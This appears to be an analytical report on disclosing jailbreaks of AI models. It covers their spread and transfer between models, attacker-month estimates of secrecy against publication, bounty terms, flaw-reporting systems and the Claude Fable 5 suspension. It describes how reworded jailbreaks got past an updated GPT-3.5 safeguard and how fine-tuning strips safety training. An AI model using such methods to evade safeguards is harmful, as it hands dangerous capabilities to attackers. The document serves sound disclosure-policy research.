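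Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, so that developers would not notice it. Attackers can therefore have a jailbreak for months before it is posted publicly.

To test whether jailbreaks transfer between models, Shen and colleagues took 55 from the larger families, most of them aimed at ChatGPT, and tried them on six models with 390 forbidden questions. The best jailbreak for Google's PaLM 2 got answers 91% of the time, compared with 53% for the plain questions. The average jailbreak got answers only 56% of the time, so most barely helped against that model. But an attacker will use the best one, and the best one for each model succeeded at least 91% of the time.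 For Dolly, an open model, this is weak evidence of transfer, because Dolly answered 86% of the plain questions anyway.

The high answer rates without a jailbreak also show that many of the questions were mild, such as requests for legal opinions or campaign emails. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of the questions about illegal activity when asked plainly, 52% with the average jailbreak and all of them with the best. Shen and colleagues measured what someone could have got from the model, but did not observe anyone using the answers to do harm.

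The repair came late. The earliest jailbreak in the most widespread family appeared on 8 January 2023. Shen and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-3.5 from that year:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success of the 55 jailbreaks | Success of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

An effective fix therefore took about ten months. The November version refused even simple arithmetic when the question came inside one of the old jailbreaks, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that detected the jailbreaks themselves. But three jailbreaks from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time, and small automatic changes to the wording raised the best result from 48% to 86%. Getting past the new safeguard usually took fewer than ten attempts. A published jailbreak can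 thus remain useful after a fix, as a starting point for new jailbreaks.

### Models that people can download

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, one change to a safety classifier protects against misuse by every user at once. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) contrasts such central fixes with those that require many people to act. Its example is a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand in every affected building.

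When a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer can't fix a jailbreak in the copies people already have. The developer can release a safer version and ask people to switch, and responsible companies will probably switch. But an attacker who has saved the old weights can keep running them on a private computer, where the developer can't delete the file, add a classifier, see the requests or ban the user. A jailbreak that works on the saved copy will always work on it, even if every hosted model has blocked it.

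Someone who has a model's weights may not need a jailbreak. A little further training can undo much of a model's safety training, as Qi and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and anyone with the weights can attempt this without asking the developer. Publishing a jailbreak for a model with public weights may therefore add little to the danger. The larger danger may be that the attack also works on a more capable hosted model.

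### A comparison in attacker-months

How much publishing a jailbreak increases misuse depends heavily on how quickly the jailbreak is fixed. As an invented example, suppose testers find a universal jailbreak for a hosted model. The table counts attacker-months over the first year, where one attacker-month is one attacker who can use the jailbreak for one month.

| What happens | Calculation | Attacker-months |
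|---|---|---|
| The testers keep it secret, and two more attackers find it at the start of each month | 2 × (12 + 11 + … + 1) | 156 |
| The testers report it privately, and the developer fixes it after one month | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| The testers publish it to 200 attackers, and the developer fixes it in three days | 200 × 0.1 | about 20 |
| The testers publish it to 200 attackers, and nobody fixes it | 200 × 12 | 2,400 |

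Publishing a jailbreak does the most harm if nobody fixes the flaw, but it does far less harm than a year of secrecy if the fix comes quickly. If the jailbreak stays secret, k attackers find it each month and it works for n months, the total misuse is k × n(n + 1)/2 attacker-months. If it is published, A attackers copy it and it works for T months, the total is A × T. With two attackers finding a secret jailbreak each month and 200 copying a published one, publication does less harm than a year of secrecy if the fix comes within about 23 days.

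The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Secret for a year | Private report | Published and fixed in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 2 | 20 |
| The developer takes four months to act on the private report | 156 | 20 | 20 |
| Only one attacker every ten months finds the jailbreak | 7.8 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Each attacker passes it to one more every month, until 200 have it | 1,440 | 2 | 20 |
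| Publication reaches 2,000 attackers | 156 | 2 | 200 |
| The fix stops only half of the attackers | 156 | 79 | 1,210 |

Private reporting does best or ties for best in every row, but only because the developer acts on the report. If the developer ignores it for a year, the total is 156 again, and publication that forced a repair within three days would have been better. This is the strongest practical argument for publishing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect some researchers to publish for this reason when private channels fail.

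If fewer than about one attacker every four months finds a jailbreak, keeping it secret does less harm than publishing it and having it fixed in three days. But secrecy looks far worse if attackers share what they find, as the Discord users did.

The last row may be the most realistic, given what happened to GPT-3.5. After an incomplete fix, 100 people can still get past the safeguards if the jailbreak was published, compared with only the few who found the flaw themselves if it was reported privately. A developer that announces a fix within days may have blocked only the published wording.

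Counting attacker-months also treats all attackers as equally dangerous. Those who find a jailbreak on their own are probably more skilled than those who copy one. If each of them did ten times as much harm as a copier, the private report would lead to as much harm as publication with a three-day fix. But many skilled attackers would succeed without a published jailbreak, so publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Clear instructions and ready-made code widen this zone to include people with less skill.

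The calculation covers only the jailbreak technique. If the published report also includes a harmful answer, someone can save it and use it long after the developer has blocked the technique.

### Attacks on software after disclosure

Data on what happens after publication come mostly from ordinary software. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that are not yet public, using records from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. They searched the download history for malicious files that antivirus programs had linked to known flaws, to see whether any had circulated before the flaw became public.

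"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of cyberattacks, identified 18 software flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. For 11 of them, this early use had been unknown until the study. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, and the longest went on for 30 months. Most hit only a few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw.

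The rise is consistent with the idea that publication helps attackers who could not have found the flaw themselves, but it doesn't show that disclosure caused all of it. Some flaws may have become public because someone noticed attacks that were already spreading. Software makers also release repairs on or soon after the day of disclosure, and part of the rise may come from attackers studying those repairs to learn what they fix. The method could also miss early attacks whose files no antivirus program ever detected, which would make the rise look larger than it was.

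More attacks also don't necessarily mean more damage. Bilge and Dumitras concluded that attackers mostly used undisclosed flaws against chosen targets. Their data included Stuxnet, the 2010 worm aimed at industrial control systems, and one attack of that kind may do more damage than thousands of crude copies. Without disclosure, the targeted attacks might have continued for years. Judging the policy would require comparing the total damage with and without disclosure, and nobody can observe both for the same flaw.

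Attacks that follow the disclosure of a software flaw succeed largely because people are slow to install repairs. According to research that Bilge and Dumitras cite, a typical Windows user at the time had to keep up with 14 separate update systems. Users of a hosted AI model install nothing, so a developer with a good fix can end the attacks that follow a published jailbreak the day the fix is ready. Saved copies of downloadable models will never receive the fix, so they remain vulnerable.

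### How often others find the same flaw

The case for secrecy depends on how often attackers would find the flaw anyway. Intelligence agencies consider this when deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. In 2017 Ablon and Bogart, of the US research institute RAND, estimated how often others find the same flaw, using a private collection of zero-day flaws from 2002 to 2016.

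According to CyberScoop, others had discovered 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The average flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years. Ablon warned in the slides for *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2017 Black Hat talk with Trey Herr, that the rate depends heavily on the time interval. A steady 5.7% a year would compound to 56% over 14 years, but the actual figure was 40%, so a rate for one period can't be scaled to another.

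If jailbreaks behaved like these flaws, secrecy would be quite safe, because a rate of 5.7% a year would reduce the 156 attacker-months in the example to less than 0.4. But the estimate is a poor guide even for software. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that it shows how often flaws become public, which is not quite what critics of government secrecy most want to know. Such data don't include flaws that attackers find and keep secret.

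Jailbreaks also differ from software flaws in how easy they are to find, because an attacker can use any jailbreak that works, not just the one the red team found. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 so easily that publishing another would have added little. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a published jailbreak for either would have given many people something they could not easily get elsewhere. It is therefore reasonable to include how easily others could find a jailbreak in any rating of its severity.

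This leaves developers in an awkward position. The better a model's safeguards, the more harm a leaked jailbreak can do, because it is scarcer.

### Reports of misuse by Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training members to jailbreak AI models so that they can use them to troubleshoot weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in cyberattacks.

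Both accounts are secondhand and very short. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't name the models or say whether the answers were correct or whether an attack succeeded because of them. They also don't say where the groups got the jailbreaks. The groups may have copied them from a public post, bought them or worked them out by trial and error. If the reports are accurate, people who intend serious harm consider jailbreaking worth learning, but the reports are not evidence that a red team's publication helped them.

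Shen and colleagues have the opposite gap in their evidence, because they know when and where people posted jailbreaks but not who used them or for what. A developer could learn more by searching its records from before and after publication for a jailbreak's wording, then checking what the people who used it asked for and whether they had tried other jailbreaks before. This search would still miss attackers who rewrote the jailbreak or used it on another company's model.

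### When publication helps defenders

Publishing a jailbreak can improve security by warning people who didn't know they were at risk, bringing in more people to work on a solution and putting pressure on a slow developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If so, one published attack could help a developer stop many others. Independent testers also depend on publication. FAR.AI, for example, built its leaderboard mostly from jailbreak material that others had published.

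Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to weigh these benefits against how much publication helps attackers. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could understand and use it. They also ask whether defenders already have the knowledge, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

The case for publishing is strong for ordinary software flaws. Attackers can often find a flaw themselves, and the maker can usually write a fix within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it. The case is much weaker for research on making pathogens, because some viruses have no vaccine and knowing how to make a virus may not help anyone stop it.

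Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the weights of its larger GPT-2 text generators for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where people often say that attackers will find a flaw anyway and that secrecy protects nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to fix than code. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change.

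"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. It considered research such as text generation and voice imitation, so the conclusion doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak of a hosted model is closer to a software flaw, because one company can fix it for everyone, though the comparison is weaker if the fix blocks only one wording. A leaked harmful answer about a pathogen is closer to published pathogen research, because updating the model can't undo the leak.

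Researchers who want to publish often argue that someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because, if everyone in a field used it, the dangerous work would certainly be published. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. The argument that someone else will publish is stronger when the information is already public, as it was for the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected and released as a dataset. They first reported their findings to five organisations, including OpenAI, but only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper. Their dataset lets defenders test new safeguards against real attacks, but it saves attackers some of the work of finding jailbreaks.

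Testers can also announce that a model has a serious flaw but give the prompt only to the developer. As in coordinated disclosure, they withhold the technique from the public until the flaw is fixed or an agreed date arrives. Attackers may still learn from the announcement that the flaw exists, but they have to find the technique themselves, which may take longer than the repair if the model is well defended.

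## How dangerous findings are controlled, reported and disclosed

A red team's records are dangerous if they leak, so developers control who makes a finding, who reads it and how much of it is shared outside the testing programme. Each control makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's conclusions. Independent researchers work outside these controls, and what they can do with a jailbreak they find depends on which company made the model and what the jailbreak is for.

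### Controls inside a testing programme

Developers begin to control dangerous findings by choosing who can test their models. OpenAI (2026) vets applicants to its biological bounty, asking for their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires testers to use an account with an email address issued by HackerOne, which should let Anthropic connect each attack with a person. Vetting keeps attack techniques and harmful outputs away from people likely to misuse them. But it may also exclude gifted testers who have no employer, and when a company reports that nobody broke its safeguards, outsiders can't tell how good the chosen testers were.

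Even trusted testers don't need to see every part of a dangerous finding. A jailbreak specialist can find a way past a classifier without knowing whether the chemistry in the answer is right, and a chemist can judge the answer without seeing the prompt. If the developer divides the work this way, no single tester can leak both the prompt and the answer. However, testers adapt their attacks to the answers they get, so hiding the answers makes them less effective, and their failure to find a problem becomes less informative. An outside reviewer also needs access to two sets of records to follow one finding from start to finish.

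The developer has to protect the saved prompts and answers for as long as it keeps them. It can store them on a separate encrypted system, log every access and delete the harmful answers once specialists have graded them. This helps protect against theft and against access by staff who don't need it. But deleting the answers removes the evidence a later reviewer would need to check the grades. The developer still has to keep the prompts to rerun old attacks on new versions of the model.

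Testers can avoid producing some dangerous material by using harmless stand-ins. To find out whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, they can have it teach the novice to handle a harmless microbe that requires similar techniques to a dangerous one. They can then publish the whole test so that others can repeat it. The result is informative about the dangerous task only if the two tasks share the steps that matter, and fully explaining the similarity could show attackers which steps are hard. Stand-ins also can't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because it should answer questions about a harmless microbe.

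A developer that has to share a finding outside the red-teaming programme can redact it first, removing the prompt to conceal the technique and the key steps of the answer to conceal the dangerous output. Readers then have to trust that the missing steps were correct, which is often the point in dispute. A careful redaction would keep the specialist's reasons for the rating and the share of necessary steps the model got right, without listing the steps.

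Most outsiders see only the summary in a system card. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose which versions the testers examined and when, what subjects they covered, what backgrounds they had, and selected examples that influenced decisions. Such a summary can reveal that a model is capable of something dangerous without revealing the testers' techniques or the model's outputs. But the company selects the examples, and the suggested list doesn't include the numbers of attempts and successes. Readers need those numbers to judge how much weight to give a null result, and they would be of little use to an attacker.

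A developer can reduce these drawbacks by showing the full material to a body that outsiders trust. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently. The public must then rely on the reviewers' account of the result, rather than on the company's alone.

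### An outsider's jailbreak, from report to publication

Coordinated disclosure gives independent researchers a way to get a flaw fixed before attackers learn of it. The researcher reports the flaw privately, and the developer confirms and repairs it. Other affected companies are notified, and then the researcher publishes the finding.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has helped researchers report and disclose flaws in ordinary software since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how it accepts reports, negotiates fixes with the affected companies, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. A company can't bury a flaw by ignoring it, because CERT/CC has the report too. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the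 centre can also give a flaw a public identification number, which helps software makers and users check whether a flaw they have heard about affects their products.

A researcher who discovers an AI jailbreak first has to find out where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to had not heard of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text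 box. If a report names only "Claude", staff may test the jailbreak on the wrong version and conclude that it doesn't work.

Confirming a jailbreak is harder than confirming most software flaws because a model's answers vary. In the public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March, for example, a report that hidden instructions can take over a user's AI agent counts only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in five would not qualify, although someone who used it on 1,000 agents would take over about 200. Testers and companies may also disagree about how serious a flaw is, since AI companies have no settled severity scale. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at many developers, but it still finds that companies listen, then dispute the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

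The fix is also less clear-cut for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. A software maker can usually correct the faulty code and release a new version, but a jailbreak has no faulty lines to correct. According to an old page, OpenAI's bug bounty on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, excluded jailbreaks because they are not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Developers can still block some jailbreaks quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a classifier that, by its own account, stops one newly reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more coding requests that are harmless. That figure applies to the technique as reported, and a slightly reworded version might get through, as happened with OpenAI's 2023 fix for GPT-3.5. Anthropic's draft severity scale also allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to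 fix. An embargo that lasts "until the fix" may therefore have no clear end, so an agreed date protects the researcher better.

Other developers need to hear about the jailbreak as well. For a flaw in a shared component such as Log4j, a coordinator can look for companies that use the component. Finding out which models a jailbreak affects requires trying it on each one, which may break each company's terms of use. Telling more companies makes a leak before the fix more likely. If each of ten companies had a 2% chance of leaking the report (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. But if only one company hears of the jailbreak, the other nine companies' models stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

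Companies' rules differ most on publication. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share details publicly after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, though the release of a fix or a compelling security reason can change the timing. It offers no such deadline to people who find biological jailbreaks in its own models.

### Bounty terms in 2026

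Two bounties for biological jailbreaks pay well but require a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's newer cyber programme requires no such agreement and pays nothing.

| | Anthropic, biological | OpenAI, biological | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | 16 March 2026 | 9 July 2026 | Opened around 1 July 2026 |
| What it accepts | New universal jailbreaks that get past the classifiers and answer a set of biological questions | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set biological test, on GPT-5.6 and later models as OpenAI adds them | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
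| Reward | Up to $35,000 | $50,000, or less for a partial success | None |
| Who may take part | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Anyone |
| May the finder publish? | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Not under the wording of the earlier GPT-5.5 programme | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
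| May the finder tell other developers? | Only with Anthropic's consent | Not clearly | Yes |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked testers to find one prompt that got answers to all five biological questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Its confidentiality agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI doubled the $25,000 reward and made the bounty an ongoing programme. The July announcement mentions the agreement but doesn't say what it covers, so the original wording is the fullest available publicly.

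Anthropic lets testers say publicly that its biological bounty exists and that they took part. Without permission, they may not reveal any jailbreak, the test questions, how the safeguards work, which models they tested or who else took part. Anthropic may use, store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. A tester who succeeds therefore can't say so publicly unless Anthropic agrees. If Anthropic also said nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had won the bounty.

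The published terms of the two paid bounties specify biological risks and don't mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the bounties as covering all four. Someone with a jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons therefore has no obvious bounty to submit it to.

OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although the company may consider a flaw case by case if it leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. Google's bounty recognises four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them. Longpre and colleagues report that Google directs content violations, including harmful answers produced by jailbreaks, to other channels. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also exclude jailbreaks and limit their programmes to conventional security problems, such as stolen data or access to other people's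 accounts. xAI refers people who find problems with its models to an email address.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's case against the current rules

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak often has no good choice. Many AI companies have no official way to report it. Bounty programs may require permanent silence from researchers who join, and posting the jailbreak online instead would give it to attackers. Companies also judge how serious each finding is, usually by unpublished rules, and they have a reason to understate it because a serious jailbreak makes them look bad.

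In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several very harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a massively destructive chemical weapon. He got an automated reply and heard nothing more. This is one side's account of a single case, and xAI may have read the message and fixed the flaw without answering. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the company has fixed the flaw or never read the email, and so can't judge when it would be safe to publish.

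Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could later help someone prove negligence. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but backed away from it after public criticism. The testimony shows that liability matters to at least one developer, but not that it has stopped any company from answering a report. Ignoring a report would also give a company little legal protection, because the sender still has a copy.

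Strict confidentiality agreements may also distort what a bounty measures. One Hacker News user wrote that OpenAI's biological bounty was well within their interests but that signing such an agreement in this area was "a lot to ask". If people like this stay away, a bounty that nobody wins is evidence only about testers willing to sign. One forum comment can't show how often people refuse to sign, but OpenAI could count the accepted applicants who withdraw after seeing the agreement.

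Both men have a stake in the matter. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, including OpenAI, and for public bodies such as the EU's AI Office. More outside testing and grading would bring organisations like his more work and influence, but FAR.AI also depends on developers' cooperation, so it takes a risk by criticising them. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and would gain from more freedom to publish. However, the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI publish support the two men's main complaint about confidentiality.

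Other parts of their case need qualifying. They ask for bounties that run all year, but both biological bounties were already ongoing when their essay appeared in August. They write that researchers outside the bounties have no safe way to report a biological or chemical jailbreak, but OpenAI has a general form for reporting harmful content, and an older edition of Anthropic's help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for universal biological jailbreaks.

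These channels don't amount to coordinated disclosure. Longpre and colleagues found in their survey that OpenAI's content form didn't provide for coordination with other organisations or for public disclosure. Anthropic refers readers to a general policy in a newer edition of its help page. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the policy covers flaws in Anthropic's computer systems, so a researcher can't be sure that this right extends to a jailbreak.

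### Google's reasons and the case for secrecy

Google relies on reporting buttons inside its products because, in its view, fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This view has some merit, because a bounty works best when one report leads to one repair, but a hundred jailbreak reports may all be variants of a single weakness in the model. OpenAI's slow and incomplete fix for GPT-3.5 fits this view. A button inside the product could also attach the conversation and the exact version to the report, details that most forms don't collect.

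But Google's buttons are unsuited to reporting a universal jailbreak. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could label an answer unsafe or harmful but had nowhere to describe how they had produced it. They received no acknowledgement and could not track the report. Google also has a form for unlawful content, with a warning that the company may take no action. A good reporting channel matters even when repairs are slow, because a company that hears of a flaw late also starts the repair late. Anthropic's June classifier suggests that at least some fixes now take weeks rather than months.

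Secrecy is easiest to defend in tests for biological weapons risks. The test questions are sensitive because they show which steps experts consider important, and the developer would have to replace them if they became public. Harmful answers and old jailbreaks can also stay useful to attackers after a fix. These are good reasons for a confidentiality agreement to cover even resolved jailbreaks, and for not letting each researcher decide what to disclose, since a researcher may not know which other models a jailbreak affects.

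The reasons for keeping a universal jailbreak's details secret do not justify hiding that someone found it, how serious specialists judged it to be or how long the repair took. This information might encourage other attackers to look for jailbreaks, but once the fix holds they learn little from it about where to look. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. This would remove much of the disadvantage that secrecy creates for outsiders, though someone other than the researcher should first check that the general description doesn't give too much away.

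They also want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for a specialist to apply them, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and its published statistics would show how often it did so. This seems a sensible compromise, because the company would keep the final decision but could not routinely give low grades unnoticed.

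### Legal protection and shared reports

Researchers take a legal risk before they report anything, because looking for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. In 2024, Longpre and other researchers argued that good-faith research on AI security deserves legal protection, which lawyers call a safe harbour. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) trace their work back to this argument. A promise not to sue would be only part of such protection, because a company can also stop a tester's work by closing the account.

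Good faith is hard to define, because an attacker who is caught can claim to have been testing. A workable rule would look at conduct, such as whether the person reported the flaw promptly, obtained no more harmful output than was needed to prove it and shared none of it. Companies already promise some protection to people who report ordinary security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover people who test for jailbreaks, because the programmes that offer them often explicitly exclude jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues still listed legal protection among researchers' needs in 2026.

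A 2024 workshop on outside testing extended the argument for protecting researchers to cover how their findings are reported. Participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) developed these ideas. It treats safety problems as reportable flaws alongside conventional security holes, so a jailbreak counts even if nobody has broken into a computer.

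FLARE-AI, which went online on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to build part of that infrastructure. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. The form therefore has six required fields and shows others, up to about 30 in total, only when they are relevant.

The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form directs the person reporting the flaw to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because possessing it can be a crime. Otherwise, FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The person can download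 the report and send it privately or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports centrally.

Reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI could save a great deal of work. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to warn a dozen organisations separately might take a researcher a day or more. But FLARE-AI also makes it easier to send a dangerous report to too many people. It preselects recipients according to the contents of the report, and these may include databases that publish AI incidents. Publication is helpful when the report concerns a biased answer or a privacy leak, but a researcher reporting a weapons jailbreak would have to remove those databases from the list and leave the harmful output out of the report. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the delivery system and that any central collection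 of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

At launch, FLARE-AI was a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its reporting routes include VINCE, CERT/CC's reporting platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists there will review the reports they receive and, if a flaw warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. During development, security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers used their comments to clarify terms and add missing options. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or better coordination, leaving that to later research, so its effect on repairs is unknown.

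### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its member companies share information about jailbreaks and ways to block them. Participants include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreement could spare researchers from contacting each company, but only if the first to receive a report passes it on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others.

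The confidentiality agreements don't have to prevent this sharing. Under Anthropic's bounty terms, testers may not pass on a jailbreak without consent, but the company may share their submissions for safety research and related purposes. It could therefore warn competitors even when the tester may not. The obstacle is more likely to be commercial, since telling a rival about a jailbreak means admitting to it and may help the rival improve its product. Longpre and colleagues also cite competitive incentives as a reason developers may withhold findings.

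Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to make the exchange less dependent on each company's goodwill. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks and have outside specialists grade the findings. It would also tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and developers would get a limited embargo to fix the problem. Afterwards the clearinghouse would pay the finder a reward, help them publish their findings, and release statistics on how often people found jailbreaks, how serious they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

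Those statistics would be especially useful to people interpreting red-team results, because no single company could decide which successes to count. But the clearinghouse would have to store material that FLARE-AI deliberately doesn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it could host shared jailbreak data for training classifiers, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Developers would also pay for the rewards, so the clearinghouse would need protection against a company that threatened to withdraw its money after a bad grade.

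The proposed clearinghouse doesn't exist yet. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. That one might accept a jailbreak that helps people attack computers, but it's not clear that a biological jailbreak would belong there.

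## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the rating of jailbreak severity

In June 2026, a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. AI companies and governments had no agreed scale of jailbreak severity that could have settled it. Anthropic published a draft scale within days of the model's return, and the Frontier Model Forum released a similar one in November.

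### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was meant for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. In the worst case, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

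Amazon is a Glasswing partner and also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Its researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report and on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, put export controls on both models.

The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models. Anthropic says that the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. American companies that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software also lost access, although the Amazon report was about Fable 5. American criminals could use the same jailbreak, so a nationality rule makes more sense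 if officials were mainly worried about foreign governments and hackers.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new safety classifier. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only approved organisations could use it.

### Who says what

Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its models back.

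| Claim | Source | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The models went offline on 12 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July | Anthropic | Yes, users could see it happen |
| The jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work | Anthropic | Only with the prompts and answers from Amazon's report |
| Weaker models can do the same | Anthropic | Only with the same vulnerable code |
| Hostile users might exploit the jailbreak | Commentary on the officials' motives | No |
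| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Only with the technique |
| The safeguards are very strong | Anthropic, reporting the view of government testers | Only if the testers publish their results |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June | Anthropic | One counterexample would refute it |

The government's reasons are the hardest part to establish. Anthropic says only that the order came after officials learned of the Amazon report. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says officials feared hostile use, but in a commentator's words, not theirs. They could have feared the jailbreak itself, what attackers might discover by building on it, or the model's abilities in general. Blocking one technique addresses only the first of these concerns.

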